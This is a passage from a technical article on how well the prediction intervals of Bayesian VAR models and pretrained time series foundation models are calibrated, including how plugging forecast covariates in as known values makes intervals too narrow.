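|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One quarter ahead** | | | | |
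| GDP growth | 1.00, 95% | 1.02, 72% | 1.09, 85% | 1.06, 71% |
| Unemployment | 1.00, 88% | 1.00, 68% | 1.01, 84% | 0.98, 73% |
| Inflation | 1.00, 86% | 1.00, 65% | 1.04, 74% | 1.04, 72% |
| Funds rate | 1.00, 95% | 0.90, 73% | 1.08, 91% | 0.94, 79% |
| **Two years ahead** | | | | |
| GDP growth | 1.00, 91% | 1.07, 72% | 0.85, 92% | 0.86, 73% |
| Unemployment | 1.00, 90% | 1.03, 74% | 0.67, 80% | 0.69, 70% |
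| Inflation | 1.00, 95% | 1.00, 67% | 1.04, 84% | 0.98, 80% |
| Funds rate | 1.00, 86% | 1.09, 63% | 0.79, 74% | 0.78, 63% |

One quarter ahead, the rolling VAR's intervals covered 74% to 91% of outcomes with constant variance and 71% to 79% with stochastic volatility. A constant-variance VAR estimated on all the data since 1961 covered 84% to 95%. The single-series models with constant variance overcovered at least as much as the rolling VAR, so the extra series did not cause the overcoverage.

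The intervals were much too wide. If the errors are normal and unbiased, a nominal 70% interval that covers 95% of outcomes has a spread-error ratio of about 1.9. Berkowitz's transformed errors for the single-series growth forecasts had a variance of 0.27 when it should have been 1, which also implies a stated standard deviation about 1.9 times too large.

With five variables, four lags and 80 quarters of data, the least-squares formula for regressions with many predictors implies that nominal 70% intervals cover only about 56% of outcomes. Clark's VARs avoided this undercoverage because the prior restrains the coefficients, the simulations allow for coefficient error, and the estimation data included volatile years.

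Ranking the models by RMSE and by coverage gives different results. For growth one quarter ahead, no model had a lower RMSE than the single-series model with constant variance, but that model's coverage was 25 percentage points too high. For inflation two years ahead, a simpler rolling VAR without the steady-state prior had errors 79% larger than the single-series model's, but it covered 66% of outcomes, much closer to the nominal 70% than the single-series model's 95%.

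The funds rate two years ahead is the clearest case of better accuracy with undercoverage. The VAR with stochastic volatility cut the RMSE by 22%, and its intervals covered 63% of outcomes. When Clark estimated it on all the data since 1961, the RMSE reduction was 17% and coverage was 57%. Neither coverage shortfall is statistically significant, because two-year forecasts overlap and the 88 outcomes contain only 11 separate two-year periods. The single-series model with stochastic volatility also covered 63%, but its RMSE was 9% above the benchmark, so the VAR was more accurate than that model without covering fewer outcomes.

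Adding stochastic volatility also changed the VAR's point forecasts, mostly improving them at short horizons. The model gives less weight to volatile quarters when it estimates the coefficients, so a few extreme observations distort the estimates less.

Clark also scored the joint forecast of all four variables with a log score, which measures how much probability a model gave to what happened. Lower is better in his version. One quarter ahead, the single-series models with stochastic volatility scored 7.6 and the constant-variance VAR scored 8.5, so letting the variance change helped more than adding series. Two years ahead, the constant-variance VAR did better, scoring 13.0 against 15.4 for the single-series models. The VAR with stochastic volatility was best at both horizons (7.3 and 12.4). The VARs also had the steady-state prior, so the extra series may not explain all of their advantage.

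### Variance from the wrong years

US growth and inflation were much more volatile in the 1970s and early 1980s than in the two decades that followed, which economists call the Great Moderation. A model with a constant variance averages the variances of the two periods. If growth shocks had a standard deviation of 4 points from 1961 to 1984 and 2 points afterwards, nominal 70% intervals would have the following coverage, ignoring estimation error.

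| Forecast date | Actual standard deviation | All data since 1961 | Latest 80 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1995 | 2 | 93% | 90% |
| Start of 2005 | 2 | 91% | 70% |
| Start of 2005, if volatility returns | 4 | 60% | 40% |

The real intervals showed much the same pattern. In Clark's charts, the intervals from both constant-variance VARs were mostly much wider than those from the stochastic volatility model until the late 1990s. In the last decade of the sample, the rolling VAR's intervals were close to the stochastic volatility model's, but those from the VAR that used all the data were still much wider.

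The last row of the table shows the danger of a rolling window. By 2005 the window contains only calm quarters, so its intervals have exactly the right coverage until volatility returns, and then they miss 60% of outcomes instead of 30%. The model whose sample still includes the 1970s does better in that case. Clark gives examples of errors in both directions. A constant-variance forecast of growth in 2007, estimated on 1960 to 2006, would probably have had far too wide an interval, and a forecast of 2009 made in late 2008, estimated on data since 1985, would probably have had too narrow an interval.

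Stochastic volatility shortens the period in which intervals are wrong but cannot eliminate it, because the model's forecast of next quarter's variance is close to its estimate for this quarter. The first turbulent quarter after a calm period therefore still gets an interval that is too narrow.

### Correct coverage from a biased forecast

Clark warns that forecast bias can mask overly wide prediction intervals. For example, when the rolling VAR without the steady-state prior forecast the funds rate two years ahead, its nominal 70% intervals covered 70.5% of outcomes. However, 27.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2% above it, instead of 15% on each side.

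The model's long-run average for the funds rate was too high, and its forecasts move towards that average as the horizon grows. On average, the forecasts were too high by 0.16 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 1.25 points two years ahead. The one-quarter intervals covered 93% of outcomes. The two-year intervals were probably still too wide, but they were centred too high, so many outcomes fell below them.

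If the errors are normal, the two tail shares let us estimate the width error and the bias separately. The stated standard deviation was about 26% too large, and the bias was about 0.7 standard deviations. The coverage figure alone did not reveal either fault, and correcting only the bias would have made coverage look worse, at about 81%.

### The financial crisis and the pandemic

Clark's forecasts end just as the financial crisis peaks. In *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) studied the crisis and the first year of the pandemic with VARs of 16 monthly US series. They judged the pandemic sample too short to measure average forecast accuracy, so they compared how much probability each model assigned to the next month's outcome.

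In April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. In annualized log growth, the unit the models use, the drop was almost 200 points. At the start of the year, every model's estimated standard deviation for payroll errors was below 10, so the fall was about 20 standard deviations or more from any forecast made then. None of these variance models would have produced an interval that contained it.

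With data through April 2020, the constant-variance VAR forecast that payrolls would shrink at an annual rate of 136% in May, and its 68% band widened to 100 points or more within a year. The stochastic volatility model forecast a more plausible −18%. But it treats every change in variance as lasting, so its standard deviation for payrolls, which jumped to nearly 60 in April, was still about 20 in September. Its bands that spring were typically even wider than the constant-variance model's.

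Carriero and colleagues therefore added temporary jumps in volatility. In their preferred model, a variable's standard deviation is occasionally multiplied by a number between 2 and 20 for a single month, and the errors also have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In April this model put the standard deviation at about 90, but only about 12 of that was lasting, so its bands for later months were much narrower.

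Another option is to treat the extreme observations as missing. This gave the tightest bands in most cases, because the model then estimates the variance from calm months only and makes no allowance for another extreme month. The table shows each model's total log score minus that of the ordinary stochastic volatility model. Positive numbers are better, and a difference of 1 means the model gave the outcomes 2.7 times as much probability density.

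| Forecasts made in | Constant variance | Extreme months treated as missing | Temporary jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2007 | −385 | −7 | −42 |
| 2008–2014 | −236 | −56 | +22 |
| March 2020–February 2021 | −8,167 | −740 | +225 |

Leaving out extreme months worsened forecast scores only a little in the calm years but a lot in both crises. The scores combine errors in the point forecast with errors in the forecast's width, so they are not coverage rates. Most of the differences during the pandemic come from its first four months. From July 2020, the models with and without temporary jumps scored almost the same on one-month-ahead forecasts.

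The benefit of temporary jumps is clearer at long horizons. Carriero and colleagues compared both models for 1975 to 2017 using the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the absolute error from a point forecast to the whole predicted distribution. Two years ahead, the models' point forecasts of consumption growth and share returns were about equally accurate, with RMSE ratios of 1.00 and 1.01. But the model with temporary jumps had a 10% better continuous ranked probability score for both variables, almost entirely because of the spread and shape of its predictions.

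### Four variables or twenty-eight

In *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, Huber and Koop (2023) compared VARs with 4, 7 and 28 variables on quarterly US data, with forecasts from 1977 to early 2022. The next table shows their one-year-ahead results for VARs with constant variance and normal errors. The first number is the mean squared error relative to a 28-variable VAR with stochastic volatility (lower is better). The second is the average log score minus that model's (higher is better).

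| | 4 variables | 7 variables | 28 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.007, +0.267 | 0.984, +0.227 | 0.973, +0.133 |
| Unemployment | 1.243, −0.155 | 1.067, −0.147 | 0.990, +0.096 |
| Inflation | 1.039, +0.071 | 1.036, +0.048 | 0.954, +0.070 |

For growth, the squared error fell by about 3% from the smallest model to the largest, but the log score got worse at each step. Unemployment forecasts improved on both measures. For inflation, the squared error fell by 8%, but the log score was the same for the smallest and largest models.

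If errors were normal and the growth forecasts calibrated at every model size, a 3% lower squared error would have raised the log score by about 0.02, but the score fell by 0.13. If the small model was calibrated, a spread-error ratio of either about 0.7 or about 1.6 in the large model would produce that loss. The log score alone therefore cannot show whether the larger model's intervals were too narrow or too wide, and a few extreme quarters can dominate the average score. Huber and Koop do warn that models that cannot handle outliers underestimate the probability of extreme events.

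The largest model was still not the best after stochastic volatility was added. With normal errors, the 28-variable version's squared errors one year ahead were 5% lower than the four-variable version's for inflation and 2% lower for unemployment, but its log scores were about 0.11 worse for both. For growth, it was worse on both measures. More flexible error distributions helped most in the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the four-variable version of the flexible model beat the 28-variable benchmark.

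There are also more ways to get the variances wrong in a large VAR. Chan's (2023) review, *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, describes a popular simplification in which a single factor scales every variance and covariance together. It cuts estimation time from hours to minutes for models with dozens of variables. In 14 US series, one common component explained about 66% of the movement in volatility, so the simplification will make some intervals too narrow when one variable becomes volatile on its own, and others too wide.

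The order in which the forecaster lists the variables can also affect the forecasts. The triangular matrix $A$ in the equations above treats the first variable differently from the last, so the prior on the variances depends on the order. Chan reports an experiment by Arias, Rubio-Ramirez and Shin, who ran a four-variable VAR with its variables in every possible order. The point forecasts were essentially the same, but the predicted distributions could differ substantially. Carriero and colleagues, however, tried 640 random orders of their 16 variables around the start of the pandemic and found mostly small differences.

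### When the coefficients drift too

Some VARs let the coefficients drift as well as the variances, in case the relationships between the variables have changed. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) tests such models on GDP growth, inflation, the funds rate and a credit spread (the extra interest that riskier companies pay over Treasury bonds). It reports the coverage of nominal 68% intervals only for the whole period from 1980 to mid-2013, not separately for the 2008 crisis.

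With two lags, the standard model's intervals covered 68% of growth outcomes, 69% of funds rate outcomes and 67% of credit spread outcomes one quarter ahead. Its inflation intervals were too wide, covering 78% of outcomes. Two years ahead, coverage stayed close to 68% for the two financial variables but rose above 80% for growth and inflation.

Increasing the number of lags from two to five made the intervals much too wide. Coverage of growth two years ahead rose from 82% to 99%, and the average interval more than tripled in width. The RMSE also rose, from 0.67 to 0.92. The added lags raised the number of drifting quantities in the model from 46 to 94. Unlike in the least-squares regression, extra coefficients widen the intervals here, because the simulation includes error in the coefficients and their possible future drift.

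Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues propose letting a few common factors drive the drift of all the coefficients. For growth forecasts two years ahead from models with five lags, this cut the RMSE by almost a quarter and the interval width by 22% to 25%, and coverage was still 96% or 97%. For the funds rate one quarter ahead, the version with a single set of factors for all the coefficients and variances had intervals 12% narrower than the standard model's, but its RMSE was 17% higher and its coverage was 61%, compared with 80% for the standard model.

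In the two-lag version of that model, the funds rate intervals covered 73% of outcomes one quarter ahead, but the misses clustered. Christoffersen's independence statistic was 9.1, above the critical value of 3.84. The tests did not reject independence for the other variables at that horizon. The tests rejected far more strongly two years ahead, though the overlap between forecasts would explain some of that.

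These test results need caution because the accompanying coverage test strongly rejects growth intervals that, according to the same paper, covered exactly 68% of outcomes, so at least one of these results must be wrong. But Clark found a similar problem with the funds rate. Even with stochastic volatility, consecutive transformed errors of his rolling VAR had a correlation of about 0.48, and the model failed Berkowitz's test for that variable. The correlation may arise because the Federal Reserve tends to change its rate in a series of steps in the same direction.

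### Choosing how much to shrink

All of these VARs depend on how strongly the prior pulls the coefficients towards their default values. For a single coefficient, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average,

$$\bar\phi=\frac{\lambda P\,\phi_0+S\,\hat\phi}{\lambda P+S},$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the least-squares estimate, $\phi_0$ the default value, $S$ the sum of squared past values of the predictor, and $P$ a fixed scale. The forecaster chooses $\lambda$, which is different from the variances $\lambda_{i,t}$ above. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is the least-squares one, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the default.

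Forecasters usually choose $\lambda$ by the probability the model gives the observed data, which can be written as a product of one-step-ahead forecast densities. It therefore depends on the stated variances as well as the point forecasts. But it measures performance one step ahead, while the forecaster may care about forecasts two years ahead.

*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2026) proposes choosing $\lambda$ separately for each horizon by estimating the expected squared forecast error at that horizon. The same criterion chooses the number of lags and whether to estimate a one-quarter model and apply it repeatedly or to regress the value several quarters ahead directly on today's data. The direct regression is less precise but less biased if the model is wrong. In simulations, the new criterion did only slightly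 worse than the usual one when the VAR was correct, and substantially better when it was not.

The choice of method can change the intervals even though the criterion does not score them. A forecaster who repeats a one-quarter model calculates the two-year variance from one-quarter errors and the estimated coefficients, so a mistake in the coefficients also affects the interval width. The direct regression can estimate that variance from two-year errors. The two methods may give intervals of different widths even when their point forecasts agree, and a forecaster needs past coverage or a score for the whole distribution to choose between them.

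## Pretrained time series models that forecast from forecast covariates

A VAR forecasts its covariates along with its target, so its simulated futures include the uncertainty about both. Many newer models accept a covariate's future values as an input and treat them as known. If those values are forecasts, like the Saturday temperature forecast a baker uses, the intervals become too narrow, even when the point forecasts improve.

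Most models that can use forecast covariates are pretrained networks such as TimesFM-3. These are called time series foundation models, and they can forecast a new series without refitting. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Its model, t0-alpha, has 102 million parameters. It cuts each series into patches of 32 consecutive values, then alternates between combining patches along time within one series and combining patches from different series that cover the same time steps. For each future step it outputs five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. Much of its training data is synthetic, including series in which the developers built known links between covariates and targets.

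### Covariates with and without a known future

Past covariates, such as sales at the bakery's second branch, have values only up to the forecast date. Known-future covariates, such as public holidays or a promotion the baker has already planned, also have values for the dates ahead. Temperature is in between, because the baker has measurements for the past but only a weather forecast for Saturday.

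Both known-future and past covariates can improve forecasts a lot. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha with and without covariates on a public benchmark and measured skill, the percentage by which its quantile loss was below that of a seasonal naive forecast. Known-future covariates raised skill from 36.7% to 43.0% across 30 tasks, and past covariates raised it from 32.9% to 35.6% across 12 others. For German electricity prices, adding the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of demand and of solar and wind generation halved the loss. But covariates worsened the forecasts on 11 of the 30 known-future tasks, by up to 15%.

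Tests of this kind can make a model look better than it is if they use future values that would not have been available in practice. One benchmark of electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria supplies the measured temperature of the day being forecast. A real forecaster would have only a weather forecast, so the benchmark does not measure how the prediction intervals perform when the model uses one.

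### The variance that a single path leaves out

Let $Y$ be the future value of the target and $X$ the future value of the covariate, both given everything the forecaster has observed. The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\right]+\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid X]\right).$$

Forecast variance is the sum of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew the covariate and the variance caused by not knowing it. A model that treats one path of future covariate values as known accounts for only the first.

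Suppose $Y = 0.8X + e$, where the forecast of $X$ has an error variance of 1 and $e$ is independent noise with a variance of 0.36. The forecast error for $Y$ then has a variance of 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1. A forecaster who plugs in the mean forecast of $X$ gets the right point forecast for $Y$ but a stated variance of 0.36, so the stated standard deviation and the spread-error ratio are both 0.6. By the coverage formula from the first section, a nominal 80% interval covers about 56% of outcomes.

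More generally, if uncertainty about the covariate accounts for a share $q$ of the target's variance, the spread-error ratio is $\sqrt{1-q}$. The table assumes normal errors.

| Share of the variance due to the covariate | Coverage of a nominal 80% interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 64% | 56% | 76% |
| 75% | 48% | 67% |
| 90% | 31% | 46% |

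Undercoverage is therefore worst for the most informative covariates. When a covariate almost determines the target, the model predicts a tiny variance, but uncertainty in the covariate can add much more. That uncertainty adds little variance if the covariate barely affects the target.

As in the bakery example from the first section, the RMSE can improve while the interval score gets worse. If a forecast that uses only the target's past has calibrated intervals and an error variance of 1.2, adding the forecast covariate lowers the RMSE from 1.10 to 1.00 but raises the average score of the 80% intervals from 3.8 to 4.1.

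Pretrained models do learn the smaller variance from the data they receive. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulation with the same numbers as above, in which $X$ was unforecastable noise. Five pretrained models received 512 past values of both series. Without future values of $X$, their mean absolute errors were about 0.79, close to the 0.80 that theory gives for a variance of 1. With the true future values, four of the models reached 0.49 to 0.50, close to the 0.48 for a variance of 0.36. The fifth, CITRAS-FM, barely used the covariate and stayed at 0.78.

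### Three routes from the covariate to the target

Choi and colleagues then tested what happens on real data when the future covariate is a forecast. The five models were Chronos-2 from Amazon, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, t0-beta (the 256-million-parameter successor to t0-alpha) and CITRAS-FM, a much smaller model from Hitachi. They used three pairs of series from a public benchmark:

- temperature and electricity load, forecast 168 hours ahead
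- wind speed and the power output of wind turbines, forecast 96 half-hours ahead
- customer numbers and sales at Rossmann drugstores, forecast 48 days ahead

Each model forecast the target in three ways, without using the covariate's actual future values. The direct route gave the model the histories of both series and had it forecast them together. The median route took the covariate's median from that direct forecast, fed it back to the same model as if it were the known future, and forecast the target again. This route added no new information. The sampled route drew 100 possible covariate paths, forecast the target once for each, and combined the results.

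Drawing a path takes some care, because the models only output quantiles for each step separately. These do not show whether a windy noon makes a windy one o'clock more likely. Choi and colleagues used a Gaussian copula to add the missing link:

1. Draw a sequence of normal random numbers, each correlated with the one before it as strongly as neighbouring values were in the covariate's history.
2. Convert each number to a probability between 0 and 1.
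3. Read off the covariate value that the model's forecast assigns to that probability at that step.

Each step keeps the distribution that the model forecast, and only the connection between steps changes. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test by the same group on 14 forecasting tasks. The linked paths scored about 22% better on a measure of dependence over time than paths whose steps were drawn independently.

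How the 100 target forecasts are combined also affects the width of the interval. Choi and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities and read the interval from the combined distribution, which is wide if the 100 forecasts disagree. Averaging the endpoints of the 100 intervals would have ignored that disagreement and, in the example above, would give an interval as narrow as the one from the plugged-in mean.

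### Smaller point errors and much narrower intervals

On the wind task, the median route lowered the mean absolute error of all five models by 0.8% to 3.0% and made their 80% intervals much narrower. The figures below are in the units of the power data.

| Model | Point error, direct | Point error, median path | Interval width, direct | Interval width, median path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 251.2 | 249.1 | 789 | 262 |
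| TimesFM-3 | 243.8 | 239.4 | 728 | 108 |
| TiRex-2 | 211.7 | 205.3 | 620 | 71 |
| t0-beta | 207.4 | 202.4 | 758 | 107 |
| CITRAS-FM | 227.8 | 223.0 | 436 | 197 |

TimesFM-3's accuracy improved by only 2% while its intervals shrank to one-seventh of their width, so coverage fell from 71.8% to 25.5%. With sampled paths, coverage rose to 72.5%. The next table gives the coverage of the nominal 80% intervals for all three tasks. Each cell lists the direct, median and sampled routes in that order. The last two rows show a state-space model, which estimates a hidden signal behind the target, and a VAR. Choi and colleagues fitted both to each history separately.

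| Model | Temperature to load | Wind speed to power | Customers to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 69.4 / 46.2 / 65.7 | 71.9 / 46.1 / 65.2 | 76.5 / 37.4 / 73.9 |
| TimesFM-3 | 71.2 / 53.2 / 66.5 | 71.8 / 25.5 / 72.5 | 83.0 / 36.9 / 78.2 |
| TiRex-2 | 71.4 / 60.9 / 66.0 | 84.1 / 30.5 / 79.8 | 81.8 / 47.9 / 77.8 |
| t0-beta | 70.3 / 59.3 / 65.1 | 79.9 / 30.2 / 68.5 | 82.4 / 36.6 / 80.3 |
| CITRAS-FM | 46.2 / 39.0 / 43.0 | 53.0 / 34.4 / 43.5 | 66.5 / 56.5 / 57.1 |
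| State-space model | 77.8 / 67.1 / 73.9 | 81.5 / 41.2 / 80.3 | 74.9 / 28.1 / 74.4 |
| VAR | 57.9 / 51.1 / 56.4 | 76.7 / 57.4 / 76.1 | 84.7 / 56.3 / 83.9 |

The median route had the lowest coverage in all 21 cases. That includes the two classical models, so the loss does not come from some peculiarity of pretrained networks. For those two models, the algebra of normal distributions gives the loss exactly. If the future target and covariate are jointly normal with means $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_X$, then for a supplied value $x$ the target has

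$$\text{mean } \mu_Y+\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu_X), \qquad \text{variance } \Sigma_{YY}-\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY},$$

where the $\Sigma$ terms are the variances and covariances of the joint forecast. Supplying the covariate's own mean forecast, $x=\mu_X$, leaves the point forecast unchanged but still subtracts the second term from the variance. In the earlier example, that is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

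Choi and colleagues also gave the models the measured wind speeds. The quantile loss of four models fell by about 80%, and their 80% intervals covered between 80.5% and 90.4% of outcomes. The narrow intervals were therefore about right when the wind was known, and most of the uncertainty about power came from uncertainty about wind.

Across the 15 pairs of pretrained model and task, sampling typically recovered 77% of the coverage gap between the median and direct routes, although recovery ranged from 6% to 102%. Overconfident covariate forecasts may partly explain the remaining shortfall. For example, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals for wind speed contained only 72.9% of the measured values, so paths drawn from that forecast vary too little. The method also cut off each predicted distribution at its 10% and 90% quantiles, and extending the tails raised coverage by up to three points.

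Choi and colleagues tried two corrections based on past errors. Recalibrating the covariate forecast before sampling gave mixed results. Widening the final target interval according to how far recent outcomes had fallen outside it worked better. For Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, this reduced the average gap between actual coverage and the nominal 80% from 8.4 percentage points to 3.4, while raising quantile loss by 1% or less.

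### What the comparison can support

The study compares two ways of using a covariate with the same model and data. It does not compare either one with forecasts made without the covariate, so the smaller wind errors are not evidence that wind speed history improves power forecasts. Choi and colleagues report point errors for the median route only on the wind task.

The median route worsened the quantile loss, which scores nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, by between 1% and 15% for every pretrained model on every task. On the wind task, the middle of the predicted distribution moved slightly closer to the outcomes, but the outer quantiles moved much too far inward. A forecaster who looked only at the mean absolute error would have chosen the median route for all five models.

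The direct route was also poorly calibrated. Its coverage ranged from 46% to 84% and was below 80% in 11 of the 15 cases. The median route explains the extra loss of coverage but not the shortfall already present in the direct route. The real-data results have no standard errors because forecasts from overlapping dates are not independent, but the direction was the same in every comparison.

It remains unclear why the point errors fell when the second forecast used no new information, but another of the group's experiments suggests a partial explanation. They generated targets that copied a covariate with a delay of at least eight steps, plus noise, and asked for forecasts eight steps ahead. The covariate's history therefore contained all the useful information, and its future values were irrelevant. Supplying those future values still cut TiRex-2's error from 0.80 to 0.67 at the shorter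 delay, and TimesFM-3's from 0.80 to 0.76. A simple sparse regression on the history reached 0.49. These two networks appear to use a covariate's past better when they also receive its future values. But the irrelevant future values slightly increased the errors of t0-beta and CITRAS-FM, which had also improved on the wind task, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### A covariate that becomes unreliable on the forecast date

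A covariate's history can also cause a model to give the wrong weight to its future values. The baker's records contain measured temperatures, which are closely related to sales. If Saturday's temperature comes from a poor weather forecast, the model will still apply the close relationship it found in the measurements.

Choi and colleagues isolated this problem with simulated data. A hidden state changed slowly, the covariate followed it almost exactly, and the target equaled the state plus noise. They then replaced the covariate with an unrelated series of the same variance and persistence. In one version they replaced both the covariate's past and future, and in another they replaced only its eight future values, leaving the history intact.

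The table gives each version's mean absolute error and the coverage of its nominal 80% intervals. Without covariates, the errors were about 0.80.

| Model | Error, clean covariate | Error, past and future replaced | Error, only future replaced | Coverage, past and future replaced | Coverage, only future replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 79% | 45% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 80% | 45% |
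| TiRex-2 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 79% | 45% |
| t0-beta | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 80% | 54% |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 79% | 76% |
| State-space model | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 79% | 45% |
| VAR | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 75% | 48% |

When the whole covariate was useless, the models ignored it and their coverage stayed close to 80%. When only its future values were useless, most of the models still followed them, and their errors were about 50% larger than with no covariate at all. Their intervals also became narrower, because the covariate explained much of the target in the clean history. For TimesFM-3, the average width fell from 2.54 to 1.95. With that width and the larger error, the coverage formula gives about 46%, close to the 45% that Choi and colleagues measured.

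CITRAS-FM was hardly affected, but it also gained the least from the clean covariate, as expected of a model that makes little use of the covariate. Even when the supplied future values still had a correlation of 0.75 with the clean covariate, the other four pretrained models had coverage 9 to 16 points lower than when the history was equally degraded.

Following the unrelated series adds error to the point forecast because the series swings as widely as the real covariate, whereas a good median forecast of wind speed does no such harm because it stays near the average when there is little to go on. A weather forecast is usually closer to a good median forecast, but one that is biased or made far ahead can add some of the same error as the unrelated series.

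The results suggest giving the model past forecasts of the covariate instead of past measurements, if the forecaster has kept them. The model can then learn how closely the target follows forecasts made the same distance ahead, and its estimated variance includes their usual errors. The German price covariates are grid operators' forecasts, which may partly explain why they work so well. But the model can't predict a sudden change from any history. Even the state-space model, which had the right structure for these data, lost as much coverage as the pretrained networks.

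### Calibration of t0 without covariates

Meyer and colleagues measured the calibration of t0-alpha on the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, forecasting each series from its own past. The nominal 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes, and the nominal 50% intervals covered 47.8%. Half of the outcomes fell below the predicted median, as they should. Weighting each task equally gave coverage of 77.7% and 48.2%. These shortfalls are much smaller than those of the median route, but the test did not measure how t0-alpha's intervals behave with covariates.

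The model outputs no quantile below 10% or above 90%, and its software returns the 10% quantile when asked for the 1% quantile. A user who requests a 98% interval therefore gets the 80% interval. Meyer and colleagues tested a fix that extends each tail with an exponential curve through the two outermost quantiles. The coverage figures below are calculated from the share of outcomes they report for each quantile.

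| Nominal interval | Coverage, released software | Coverage, exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 89% |
| 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 98% | 78% | 97% |

The fix needs no retraining and roughly halved the quantile loss at the 1% and 99% levels. The newer t0-beta outputs 21 quantiles from 1% to 99%.

On 12 of the tasks, Meyer and colleagues compared t0-alpha with three other pretrained models. The 80% intervals covered 79.8% of outcomes for t0-alpha, 79.4% for TiRex, 78.3% for Toto and 74.4% for Chronos-2. Chronos-2, which forecasts the series of a data set jointly, had the smallest point error of the four on the full benchmark. That fits the pattern of a multivariate model with better accuracy and lower coverage, but the four models differ in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't show whether using related series caused the difference. About 97.5% of outcomes fell between Chronos-2's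 1% and 99% quantiles, close to the nominal 98%.

Macrocosm, a company that evaluated the t0 models independently for the same paper, tested them with covariates. It forecast hourly electricity prices in four zones of Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. Each forecast covered the next day and used 21 covariates on demand, renewable generation, power plant outages and weather. The forecasts used only data available at 9 a.m. the day before, so covariate values for the next day had to be forecasts or schedules.

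| Model | Mean absolute error ($/MWh) | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 13.78 | 82% |
| Chronos-2 | 13.90 | 75% |
| t0-beta | 14.46 | 75% |
| t0-alpha | 14.55 | 74% |
| TiRex-2 | 15.22 | 76% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.76 | 81% |

All six models were far more accurate than repeating the latest complete day's prices, which gave an error of 23.57. Four of them undercovered by four to six percentage points. The t0 models' intervals contained some price peaks but missed the extreme spikes, which cost a trader the most. TimesFM-3 had both the smallest error and coverage slightly above 80%, so a model with many covariates can be accurate without undercovering. Macrocosm did not run the models without covariates, so the size of the covariates' effect on coverage is unknown.

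### Feeding a model's own forecasts back to it

A model that forecasts in blocks can also leave out part of the variance, even without covariates. It forecasts the first block, adds the result to the history as if it had been observed, and then forecasts the next. The first block plays the role of the covariate, so if the model adds only the median, the next block's forecast leaves out the uncertainty about the first.

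In a random walk, the forecast variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, but if a model restarts each block from the median forecast, its intervals include the variance of only one block. By the end of the second block, the true variance is twice the model's estimate, and a nominal 80% interval covers 64% of outcomes. Coverage falls to 48% at the end of the fourth block and 26% at the end of the fifteenth. Series that return to a stable seasonal pattern lose less coverage, because early errors fade.

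Steinhauser (2026), in *TinyCast*, found this pattern in a very small pretrained model. TinyCast has 146,505 parameters, can run on a microcontroller, and forecasts each series from its own past in blocks of 48 steps. On GIFT-Eval its point errors were 23% below those of the seasonal naive forecast, while those of automatic ARIMA were 7% above. But its nominal 80% intervals covered only 68.0% of outcomes, and coverage fell with the forecast horizon:

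| Horizon of the task | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Short | 83.0% |
| Medium | 67.4% |
| Long | 60.0% |

The three groups don't contain the same data sets, and that alone could have produced the decline. Steinhauser therefore repeated the comparison on the 14 data sets that appear at all three horizons, and the gap between the short and long horizons widened from 23 points to 26.

Feeding back a randomly drawn quantile instead of the median changes only forecasts that need more than one block, which are 44 of the 97 tasks. It improved the interval score on 39 of them. Coverage at long horizons rose from 60.0% to 66.3%, less than a third of the way to 80%. A single random path carries some of the missing uncertainty into the next block, but unlike Choi and colleagues' 100 paths, it cannot show how far the possible futures diverge. Running many paths would multiply the computing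 time beyond what is practical on a microcontroller. The network's quantiles may also have been too narrow from the start, and Steinhauser's experiments do not separate these two causes.

Larger models can use more paths. For forecasts beyond 1,024 steps, t0-alpha carries five paths forward, one for each of its quantiles, and pools the results. Meyer and colleagues found that this lowered the loss over the whole predicted distribution by 4.8% on average compared with feeding back the median, but took about six times as long.

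A model can also be trained to forecast from its own earlier forecasts. Steinhauser trained TinyCast on sequences of four blocks, so the history it saw in training included its own medians. In an experiment on a larger version, training on eight blocks improved interval scores on 58 of the 97 tasks but did not clearly improve point accuracy or quantile loss. Steinhauser chose between versions on those last two measures, and the released model was trained on four blocks.

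## Weather ensembles: accurate averages, too little spread

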